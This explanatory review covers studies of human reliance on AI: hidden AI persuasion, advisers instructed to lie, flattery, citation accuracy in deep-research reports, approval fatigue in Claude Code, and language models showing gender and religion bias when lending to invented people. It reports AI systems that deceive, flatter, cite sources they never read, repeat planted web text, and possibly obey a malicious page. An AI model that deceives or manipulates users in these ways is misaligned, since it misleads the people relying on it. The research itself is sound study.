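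Secret persuasion mostly failed because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the secretly instructed chatbot had seen it mention the topic. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never saw a mention. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 / 0.60), still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of them saw only a few passing remarks. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar secret instruction. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

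The main comparison also favours the single conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's influence remained after a month. In their comparison with debaters, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

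Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracy. That seems right for political subjects that users rarely raise. But someone who asks an AI agent whether to have knee injections has raised the subject themselves and wants a long answer full of facts, which gives the agent a chance to persuade them that it didn't have with most of these participants.

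### Influence, action and benefit

People's opinions and actions don't always change together. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the combinations of model and instruction that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

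In the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. All eight raised signing by 16 to 24 points, a range so narrow that a correlation between the strategies' effects on opinions and on signing would be hard to detect. But opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A questionnaire about opinions would miss most of the AI's effect on these supporters.

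An AI can also influence people greatly without helping them. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, people earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz while a persuader tried to steer them. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the persuader either the right or a wrong answer to argue for. People gave the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a paid human.

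These rates include answers that people would have given anyway, so Claude's influence has to be measured against people who took the quiz alone, who got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one, a shift of 12 to 15 points. Human persuaders raised it to 78.0% and lowered it to 62.4%. Because Claude argued for each side about half the time, its effects mostly cancelled out, and people with Claude averaged about 68.8%, slightly worse than people working alone.

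Doctors often agree with an AI because both have recognised the same disease. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) introduces measures that separate such agreement from influence and applies them to four diagnostic studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. The studies covered MRI scans, X-rays and heart traces, among other tests. The paper defines influence to include changes in the clinician's confidence as well as in the diagnosis. Unlike persuasion, influence doesn't require the AI to be trying to change anyone's mind.

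One of the simpler measures divides the number of decisions that changed after the AI's advice by the number of times the AI gave advice. Users A and B from the earlier example each agreed with the AI on 81 of 100 questions, but the AI changed only 21 of their answers, so they score 0.21. Another measure is for self-anchoring, or sticking to one's own answer when it is wrong:

self-anchoring = odds of keeping a wrong answer when the AI is right / odds of correcting a wrong answer when the AI is right

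Both odds are calculated over all 100 of a user's decisions. User A kept 10 wrong answers and corrected 15, so the odds ratio is (10/90) / (15/85) = 0.63. User B kept 15 and corrected 10, so the ratio is 1.59.

In the clinical studies, agreement reached 81%, but the highest score on the researchers' influence index was only 0.27, for X-rays. Clinicians who read MRI scans scored 6.94 for self-anchoring, meaning they were far more likely to keep a wrong diagnosis than to let the AI correct it, so even a very accurate AI could not have helped them much.

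Unlike the persuasion studies, these measures can attribute changes to the AI that it didn't cause. A clinician who looks at a scan a second time may spot something new without any help, and comparing first and final diagnoses would count that change as the AI's influence. Correcting for this would require a control group that looked twice without the AI's advice.

### Five conversations with an adviser

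In most persuasion studies, people can't find out how reliable the AI is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments in which they could. The researchers preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Most people found the questions hard. One was about what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when a person in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the water. The level goes down, but only 19% of people in a trial run got this right.

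Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed. Some participants were shown the right answer after each conversation as feedback.

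The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Participant's original answer | Adviser always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, AI | Yes | Unsure, right or wrong | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | No | Unsure, right or wrong | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Yes | Confident and right | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
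| 3, AI | No | Confident and right | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | Confident, right or wrong | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

People relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong if they received feedback. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in experiment 3 could be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that people preferred the bad adviser.

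Some switching would occur by chance, and Jones and colleagues estimate how much from the person's original confidence, c, on a scale from 0 to 1:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

In experiment 1, average confidence in the original answer was only 0.21, so about 40% of people would have switched anyway. That makes the 61% who followed the always-wrong AI less alarming. In experiment 3, average confidence was 0.95, so only about 3% would have switched anyway. 21% followed the always-wrong AI, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

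The contrast between 67% and 21% partly reflects well on people's judgement. But the AI was always wrong in the fifth conversation of experiment 3, and the 67% gave up a right answer they had been very sure of because an AI with a perfect record until then argued against it. They had correctly learned that the AI was reliable, which made them easier to mislead.

Confidence did not indicate whether people had benefited. In experiment 1, people's average confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while the share who were right went from 51% to 47%.

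A headline result of Experiment 4 is that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. These figures cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start, so they mix influence with agreement. It is fairer to compare the first conversations in which the adviser disagreed, where 83% of people switched when the adviser was an AI and 50% when it was a human. People had no track record to judge the adviser by at that point, so the AI did not have to earn their trust first.

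A good track record helped the AI but made little difference for human advisers, who were other participants and often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A bad explanation may cancel out the credit an adviser gets for having been right.

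Half the participants in experiment 3 got a one-line hint from an AI naming an answer, instead of a conversation. On the last question, hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations persuaded 42%. People also learned from feedback on hints, following 25% of those from a source that had always been right and 6% of those from one that had always been wrong. They may simply have been learning how accurate the source was, as they might with a barometer. The researchers found no clear evidence that conversation helped a reliable AI build extra trust.

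These experiments are smaller than the political ones. The first three used 123, 128 and 420 psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used 386 American adults recruited online, of whom 263 received advice and 123 gave it. Participants were not paid for right answers, and conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. The AI was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, with instructions to lie if necessary. Ordinary assistants make mistakes less predictably, so a bad one should be harder to recognise.

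### True claims, false claims and flattery

If true claims were much more persuasive than false ones, people would have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues combined results from all four experiments and found that the AI's advantage when arguing for the truth was larger among people who had been more confident in their original answer. It was only about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident, but about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Unlike people who are guessing, those who know something about a subject can test an argument against what they know. In experiment 3, true hints had no advantage over false ones, probably because the hints gave an answer without any reasoning to examine.

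Human advisers were much less persuasive when they argued for falsehoods. In the fifth conversation of experiment 4, they persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI persuaded 78% and 63%, respectively, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

The AI occasionally conceded when the falsehood was too obvious. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations.

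Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, which would mean a 71% chance for someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of being persuaded. But the researchers did not randomize which people the AI flattered, so it may have flattered those who already seemed ready to agree. GPT-5 also flattered people far less often than GPT-4.5 did and was still very persuasive, so an AI can evidently be persuasive without flattery.

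### Whether people can learn whom to believe

There is evidence that people learn to resist an AI that argues for wrong answers. In experiment 1, with feedback, the always-wrong AI's success rate when it disagreed with people fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about a point with each question. Nearly all the decline came when it was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference, so the drop wasn't just due to stubborn people who resisted everyone.

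In experiment 3, people who got no feedback often rejected the AI's false claims in the first four conversations. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, those who had heard four false arguments were no more sceptical of the AI than those who had heard four true ones.

The two sets of results may differ because the participants differed in how much they knew and cared. Quiz takers working alone got 70% of their questions right, and they lost money if they were misled. Participants in the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues got 49% of theirs right, no better than guessing, and lost no money if they were misled.

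The design also made agreement useless as a guide to whether an adviser was reliable. Jones and colleagues balanced the first four questions so that participants had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. Earlier research by Pescetelli and Yeung suggests that without feedback, people trust advisers who agree with them on the things they are sure of, which works well if they are usually right about those things. In subjects they know fairly well, people can therefore probably learn more about an adviser than these experiments suggest.

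But people mostly consult an AI about things they don't know, and the pessimistic results are a better guide to those cases. Knowing a little more about a subject may not help much. Participants who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, although people who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade in general.

Feedback in ordinary life is also much worse than in experiment 1. Career or financial advice may take years to prove right or wrong, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome. Some historical and political questions are never settled. How one patient's knee responds is poor evidence about the agent that recommended the injections, but a clinic that followed several hundred patients, some with injections and some without, could learn a lot. Its findings would help the next patient only if that patient heard about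 them before reading the agent's report.

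## Reliance on cited reports and delegated work

Most experiments on advice and persuasion score one answer at a time, but a report can contain a hundred claims, and a coding agent can take hundreds of actions. Researchers study how much people rely on such work by looking at whether they open a report's sources and whether they approve, interrupt or check an agent's actions.

### Why a report is harder to measure than an answer

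*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted about 142 statements in the average report from GPT-5's deep-research mode. Even if each statement had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, only 24% of reports that long would contain no errors (0.99¹⁴² = 0.24). Readers therefore shouldn't accept or reject such a report as a whole. But to calculate RAIR and RSR for every claim, a researcher would have to ask each reader for 142 answers before they read the report, and most readers would have hardly any to give.

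Many reports also answer questions that have no single right answer. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two research agents, one using an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. Some prompts asked for special attention to long-term growth, and each agent answered every prompt six times. Among the growth reports that ranked the companies, the OpenAI agent's weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent's looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. The prompt didn't specify how to judge growth, so neither choice was a mistake, but neither agent asked the user to clarify. Someone who invests based on such a report relies on the agent's criteria as well as its facts, perhaps without noticing that the agent chose those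 criteria.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that makes its reports easier to assess by dividing a topic into smaller questions, searching for an answer to each, and attaching a confidence score to individual claims. The researchers tested how closely the agent's confidence matched its accuracy on benchmark questions. Its calibration error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.36 to 0.53 for six other models. They could not run the same test on whole reports, which have no answer key. Even if every claim had a suitable confidence score, a report could still mislead by omitting important information.

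Readers may also trust a report because they trust its sources. If a sentence about knee injections links to a trial in a medical journal, a reader who trusts the journal may trust the sentence more. But the agent chose the trial, summarised it and decided which other trials to leave out, and it may not have opened the page. In all 18 of its runs for Sharma and Suchdev, the Anthropic agent wrote its cited report from search results alone.

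### What citations do to trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) measured how much 4,927 people, representative of American adults, trusted answers to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many search pages. Some participants saw an answer presented as the work of AI, and others saw the same information presented as ordinary search results. They then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

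People trusted the information less if they thought it came from AI. Adding reference links to the AI answers raised trust, even when the links were broken or invented, and made people more willing to share the answers with a friend. The effect on trust was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, on inflation, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. It was larger among people without a college degree.

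Readers can reasonably trust an answer somewhat more when it includes links. A writer who names sources has a reason to be careful, because readers can check them and find mistakes. But this reason holds only if somebody checks, and a language model can produce a link without having read anything.

Li and Aral also tried highlighting passages to show where the AI's confidence was high or low. This lowered trust, even when the highlighting marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. A company that wants people to trust its search product therefore has a commercial reason to add links and leave out signs of uncertainty.

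In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw citations drawn at random from earlier participants' questions. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching the web after the chatbot had replied, so the answers were not based on them.

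In the chatbot experiment, even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Li and Aral found that invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones, possibly because the problem was harder to notice. Participants in the chatbot experiment could hover over a citation and see at once that the web address had nothing to do with the question, whereas a broken or invented link may look fine until someone clicks on it.

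People hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and they gave those answers lower ratings. Average trust was 7.55 for answers with random citations that people had looked at, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues treat checking as a sign of distrust, much as Ferrario treats trust as falling when monitoring rises. Their data fit that idea, but they didn't randomly assign people to check. People may have checked because they already doubted the answer, or seeing the source's address may have made them doubt it. Researchers could separate these explanations by requiring a randomly chosen half of readers to open a source.

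### How often people open the sources

People check even less in everyday searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and differences between people.

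The 1% figure is probably a little too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only clicks on the first three sources, which were all that Google showed on a computer unless the user asked for more. Google's AI Overviews often cite many more than three. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found an average of 8.5 sources in those that cited any. Another 327 overviews, about 9%, cited none. Chapekis and colleagues also collected the search pages in April, weeks after people had made the searches, so some people may have seen different links. Even if the true rate were three times as high, people would open a cited source in only about 3% of visits.

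Someone who doesn't click doesn't necessarily trust the summary. They may already know the answer or not care much whether it is right. The 1% is also an average over every kind of search, and the knee patient has much more reason to check a medical claim than someone who wants to know how long a film is.

Clicks are also hard to interpret. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, released records of more than 250,000 queries to two research tools from the Allen Institute for AI. One tool writes reports in which readers can click on a citation to see the passage behind a claim. People used the citations more as they gained experience with the tools. Haddad and colleagues treat clicking through to a paper as a sign of satisfaction, because people who click are more likely to return.

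Ding and colleagues treated hovering over a citation as a sign of doubt. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI answers more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Both can be right, because some people open a source to check a claim and others because the report made them curious. A count of clicks doesn't separate these motives. Researchers could learn more from how long readers spend on the supporting passage and whether they then correct or drop the claim in their own work.

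Checking everything is rarely practical. GPT-5's deep-research reports had about 1.4 citations per statement, or roughly 200 per report, so checking them all at a minute each would take more than three hours. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that developers should link each key claim to the specific evidence for it, point out contradictions, and make checking quick. Until they do, a reader with ten minutes can check ten citations chosen at random. If 79% of a report's citations are accurate, the chance of finding at least one inaccurate one is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%. The result tells the reader how careful to be, but not which of the unchecked citations are wrong.

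### How well the sources support the reports

To judge whether trust in a cited report is well placed, researchers have to compare its claims with its sources. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did this in August 2025 for nine AI search and research tools. They asked each tool 303 questions, 168 from a website about public debates and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 then split each answer into statements and judged whether each listed source supported each statement. The researchers compared these judgements with the citations the tool had given.

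Suppose the knee report makes ten relevant statements and contains eight citations. Six of the citations lead to a page that supports the cited statement. Two of the ten statements aren't supported by any listed page.

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements = 2/10 = 20%

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations = 6/8 = 75%

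The two measures detect different faults. If a listed trial supports a statement but the link beside it leads to a clinic's advertisement, the statement counts as supported and the citation as inaccurate. A reader who follows the link may reject a true claim.

For the debate questions, the audit also counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

| Tool | Statements per answer | One-sided answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
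| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, deep research | 141.6 | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat, deep research | 52.7 | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5, web search | 34.9 | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 30.1 | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 36.7 | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini, deep research | 23.9 | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |

The deep-research modes of You.com and Perplexity left a much larger share of relevant statements unsupported than their ordinary search modes, which left 23 to 47% unsupported. YouChat's deep-research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only about a third of them.

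The one-sidedness figures partly reflect how the researchers worded the questions. One question, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", invites a one-sided answer. However, GPT-5's deep-research mode also gave one-sided answers to questions that framed the same debate in opposite ways. Two patients could therefore get opposite impressions of knee injections, both supported by citations, if one asked why the injections work and the other asked why they don't.

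The exact percentages are less certain than the general picture. The researchers had people make 100 of the judgements about support, and these had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5's. If half the statements were supported and GPT-5 erred equally often in both directions, it would disagree with people in about one case in five. The audit also excluded the roughly 15% of sources that could not be read, some of which were behind paywalls. A medical claim supported only by a paywalled journal article would therefore count as unsupported.

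Some of the results are also hard to believe or to reconcile. GPT-5 classed 88% of the statements in Gemini's reports as irrelevant to the question. Hardly any of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports had support, yet more than half of the citations were accurate. That seems possible only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant. The audit also gives two figures for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. It is good evidence that many cited claims lacked support in 2025, but its exact ranking of the tools is unreliable.

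Later work gives a more mixed picture. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim. It also reports results from two other benchmarks. In a 2025 test by Du and colleagues, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules from DeepTRACE, so they can't show whether the tools have improved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces citation mistakes in deep-research systems to the agent that made them, because developers need to know the source of a mistake to fix it.

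Even perfect citations would show only that a report matches its sources. Zhang and colleagues found that deep-research reports can repeat and cite text planted on web pages that anyone can edit. An audit that checks whether sources support a report's claims would pass such a claim, because the cited page contains it. Signed provenance records could show who published a page, but readers would still have to decide whether to believe the publisher.

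### Approvals and interruptions

When people give an agent a task instead of a question, how closely they supervise it can show how much they rely on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code asked the user by default to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could turn on automatic approval and could interrupt the agent while it was working.

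| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn here begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The approval figures alone suggest that people supervise the agent less as they come to trust it, but the interruption figures suggest that they supervise it more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

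This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. People who have used a product 750 times mostly liked it, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. Interruptions aren't always a form of oversight, either. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Interruptions nearly doubled, but only from 5 to 9% of turns, and the technology news site The Decoder summarised the same findings by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

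There is evidence that removing approval requests may reduce oversight only slightly, because many approvals involve little scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a person who reads every command carefully will approve 99.9% of them, almost the same as the 100% approved by a person who reads nothing. Researchers need to know which commands are dangerous to tell these two people apart.

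In an experiment in the same article, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with code they depend on. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the drop during a session is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention.

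People review an agent's work more closely when there is something worth reading. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Someone who rejects a bad plan and then approves everything automatically may exercise more control than someone who clicks "approve" 200 times, although their approval rates would rank them the other way round.

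Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent is working better. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If the staff had kept intervening as often, they would have relied on it too little. Agents can also take on part of the oversight. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, though Anthropic did not establish whether it asked at the right moments.

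In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The check blocks actions it classes as risky and allows the rest without asking the user. Approval rates are therefore much less useful for measuring trust, since most users are no longer asked to approve actions. Users also now rely on a second AI system to supervise the first, and few of them will have any record to judge the second one by.

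### Researchers who keep checking

Asking people to think aloud can reveal why they click what they do, which logs don't record. Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to think aloud while exploring scientific literature with AI tools in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Eleven of the 15 had to establish trust again by checking further outputs, rather than building up a settled attitude.

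Eight of the 15 participants checked details such as names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. Checking that a source exists would not catch the problem one participant described: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." Another judged a plot by comparing its error bars and number of data points with those in their own earlier projects. All 15 also used shortcuts, such as considering whether they knew an author's previous work. Ten limited AI to tasks where a mistake would matter less.

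These researchers checked far more than the people in the browsing study did, and they had good reasons to. They knew their subjects, and their reputations would suffer if they repeated a false claim. An observer was also listening, which probably encouraged them to be thorough.

Students also check AI answers in ordinary use. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted a year of ChatGPT messages from 36 undergraduates into five kinds of use, one of which was working out how far to trust the answers. Such logs don't include any checks that students made elsewhere, such as in a textbook.

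A questionnaire at the end of a session would give each of the 15 researchers a single trust score, although most of them decided separately whether to believe each output. They seem to have behaved very differently from Claude Code users, who gave the agent more freedom over hundreds of sessions. One reason may be that Gautam and colleagues observed each person only once, and some might have become less cautious with more experience. Another may be that programmers often learn quickly when an agent has made a mistake, because the program fails to run. By contrast, a report that misstates the result of a trial reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and the reader finds the mistake only by checking the trial itself.

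## How AI systems weigh people, experts and algorithms

AI systems also have to decide whom to believe, as the knee agent must when its sources disagree. Researchers study this by making a language model the trustor. They have it play games for imaginary money, decide how much to lend to an invented person, bet on one of two forecasters, or answer a question after reading others' answers.

### The trust game

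The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the best-known of these games in 1995. In the version researchers usually give to language models, the trustor starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to send back.

Suppose the trustor sends $6. The trustee receives $18 and returns $9, so the trustor ends with 10 − 6 + 9 = $13 and the trustee with $9. If the trustee had kept everything, the trustor would have ended with $4. In general, if the trustor sends s dollars and the trustee returns a fraction f of what it receives, then

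trustor's final amount = 10 − s + 3fs = 10 + s(3f − 1)

The sender profits if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives. Economists measure trust by the amount sent, because the trustee's choice can leave the sender with a loss.

A well-known flaw in the measure is that people also send money out of generosity. Researchers check for this with the dictator game, where the experimenter still triples the money but the trustee can't return any, so anything sent is a gift. The difference between the amounts sent in the two games shows how much people send because they hope to get some back.

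### Language models as players

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran these games with models including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model played as 53 characters whose names, ages and jobs GPT-4 had made up. Nearly all the models kept to the $10 limit, and they mostly sent something. Most of the characters that GPT-4 played sent more than $5.97, the average amount people send.

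Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust closely resembles that of people, but their comparison with the dictator game, in which the recipient can't send anything back, gives some reason for doubt. People sent an average of $6.00 in the trust game and $3.60 in the dictator game, so about 40% of what they sent in the trust game depended on the chance of getting something back. GPT-4 sent $6.90 and $6.30, so only 9% of what it sent depended on that chance, and most of the money it sent in the trust game is not evidence of trust.

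Another pair of games gives better evidence of the resemblance between GPT-4 and people, since both were more willing to take a risk on a person than on a lottery with the same odds. Players could keep a fixed sum or take a risk with a 46% chance of success. When success depended on another person's cooperation, 54% of people took the risk, compared with 29% when it depended on chance alone. For GPT-4's characters, the figures were 72% and 21%.

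Xie and colleagues wanted to show that the amounts weren't random. They had the models write down their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing, and checked that these fitted the choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that the reasons a model writes don't reliably explain what it does. That is a fair objection to using the reasons as evidence, but the choices are enough without them. GPT-4 chose to trust more often as the other player became more likely to cooperate, which wouldn't happen if it chose at random.

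Most models also sent more money to a human than to an AI agent, and more to women than to men. Adding "you must not trust the other player" to the prompt lowered the amount for most models, but few sent more when told to trust. It might therefore be easier for a malicious web page to make an agent ignore good advice than to make it accept bad advice, although nobody has shown that results from a game with imaginary money carry over to web pages.

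### What people expect when they play against models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied the opposite direction, what people expect of LLMs, using a game called the beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Someone who expects the others to choose 50 should choose a lower number, but if the others reason the same way, the best choice is lower still. Players who follow this reasoning to its end, and expect everyone else to do the same, choose 0.

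The 72 students in the experiment chose numbers averaging 29 against other students and 23 against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose 0 was 4% against students and 15% against the chatbots. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the chatbots, six said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected them to cooperate so that everybody could share the prize.

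The students were wrong on both counts. The chatbots, which ran on the early models GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt the students' results, because any number below 50 beats two players who choose 50, but overestimating an AI's reasoning or its willingness to cooperate could hurt players in other games. The difference between 29 and 23 may also be partly due to practice, since every student played against people first. If the one session that began with the relevant game against people is excluded, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4 and could be due to chance.

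### Lending money to invented people

Trust games provide little evidence about which qualities in a person lead a model to trust them. Lerman and Dover (2025) tested this in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, using the three qualities from Mayer and colleagues' model but calling ability "competence". They wrote five scenarios in which a user asks about a senior manager, a friend who wants a business loan, a friend raising money for a charity, a trip guide or a babysitter. They described each person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim).

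That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 versions of each scenario. Lerman and Dover ran every version 12 times on each of five models from OpenAI and Google, 43,200 conversations in total. In each one, the model first gave its opinion of the person. It then gave a number, such as the size of the loan or the hours it would leave a child with the babysitter, except in the manager scenario, where it filled in a four-question trust scale. Finally, it rated the person's competence, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5. About 1,000 people answered the same questions, roughly 200 for each scenario.

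A regression then estimated how much each quality changed the number when the others stayed the same:

trust = b₀ + b₁ × competence + b₂ × benevolence + b₃ × integrity + effects of gender, age and religion + error

Competence and integrity mattered most for both models and people. In the babysitter scenario, this simple formula accounted for 56 to 84% of the variation in the models' answers but only 21% of the variation in people's. Lerman and Dover describe the models as more rigid than people. Part of the difference comes from the study design, because 12 runs of one model will vary less than 12 people who each have their own ideas about babysitters.

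The loan scenario gave the most worrying results. The table shows how each change in the applicant altered the loan, in dollars, for two of the models and for people. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Change in the applicant | GPT-5 | o3-mini | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One point more competence | +16,524 | +17,573 | +4,148 |
| One point more integrity | +9,902 | +10,335 | +8,910 |
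| One point more benevolence | −1,905 | −5,577 | −7,508 |
| Male instead of female | +5,415 | +7,302 | −4,270* |
| Aged 60 instead of 20 | +23,155 | +34,683 | −4,174* |
| Jewish instead of Christian | +3,017* | +13,860 | +4,518* |
| Muslim instead of Christian | −6,156 | −554* | +3,746* |

All five models offered men between $1,912 and $7,684 more than women with the same qualities. The regression already controls for how competent the model thought the applicant was, which weakens the possible defence that the age effect reflects older people's greater experience. The effects of gender and religion seem harder to defend.

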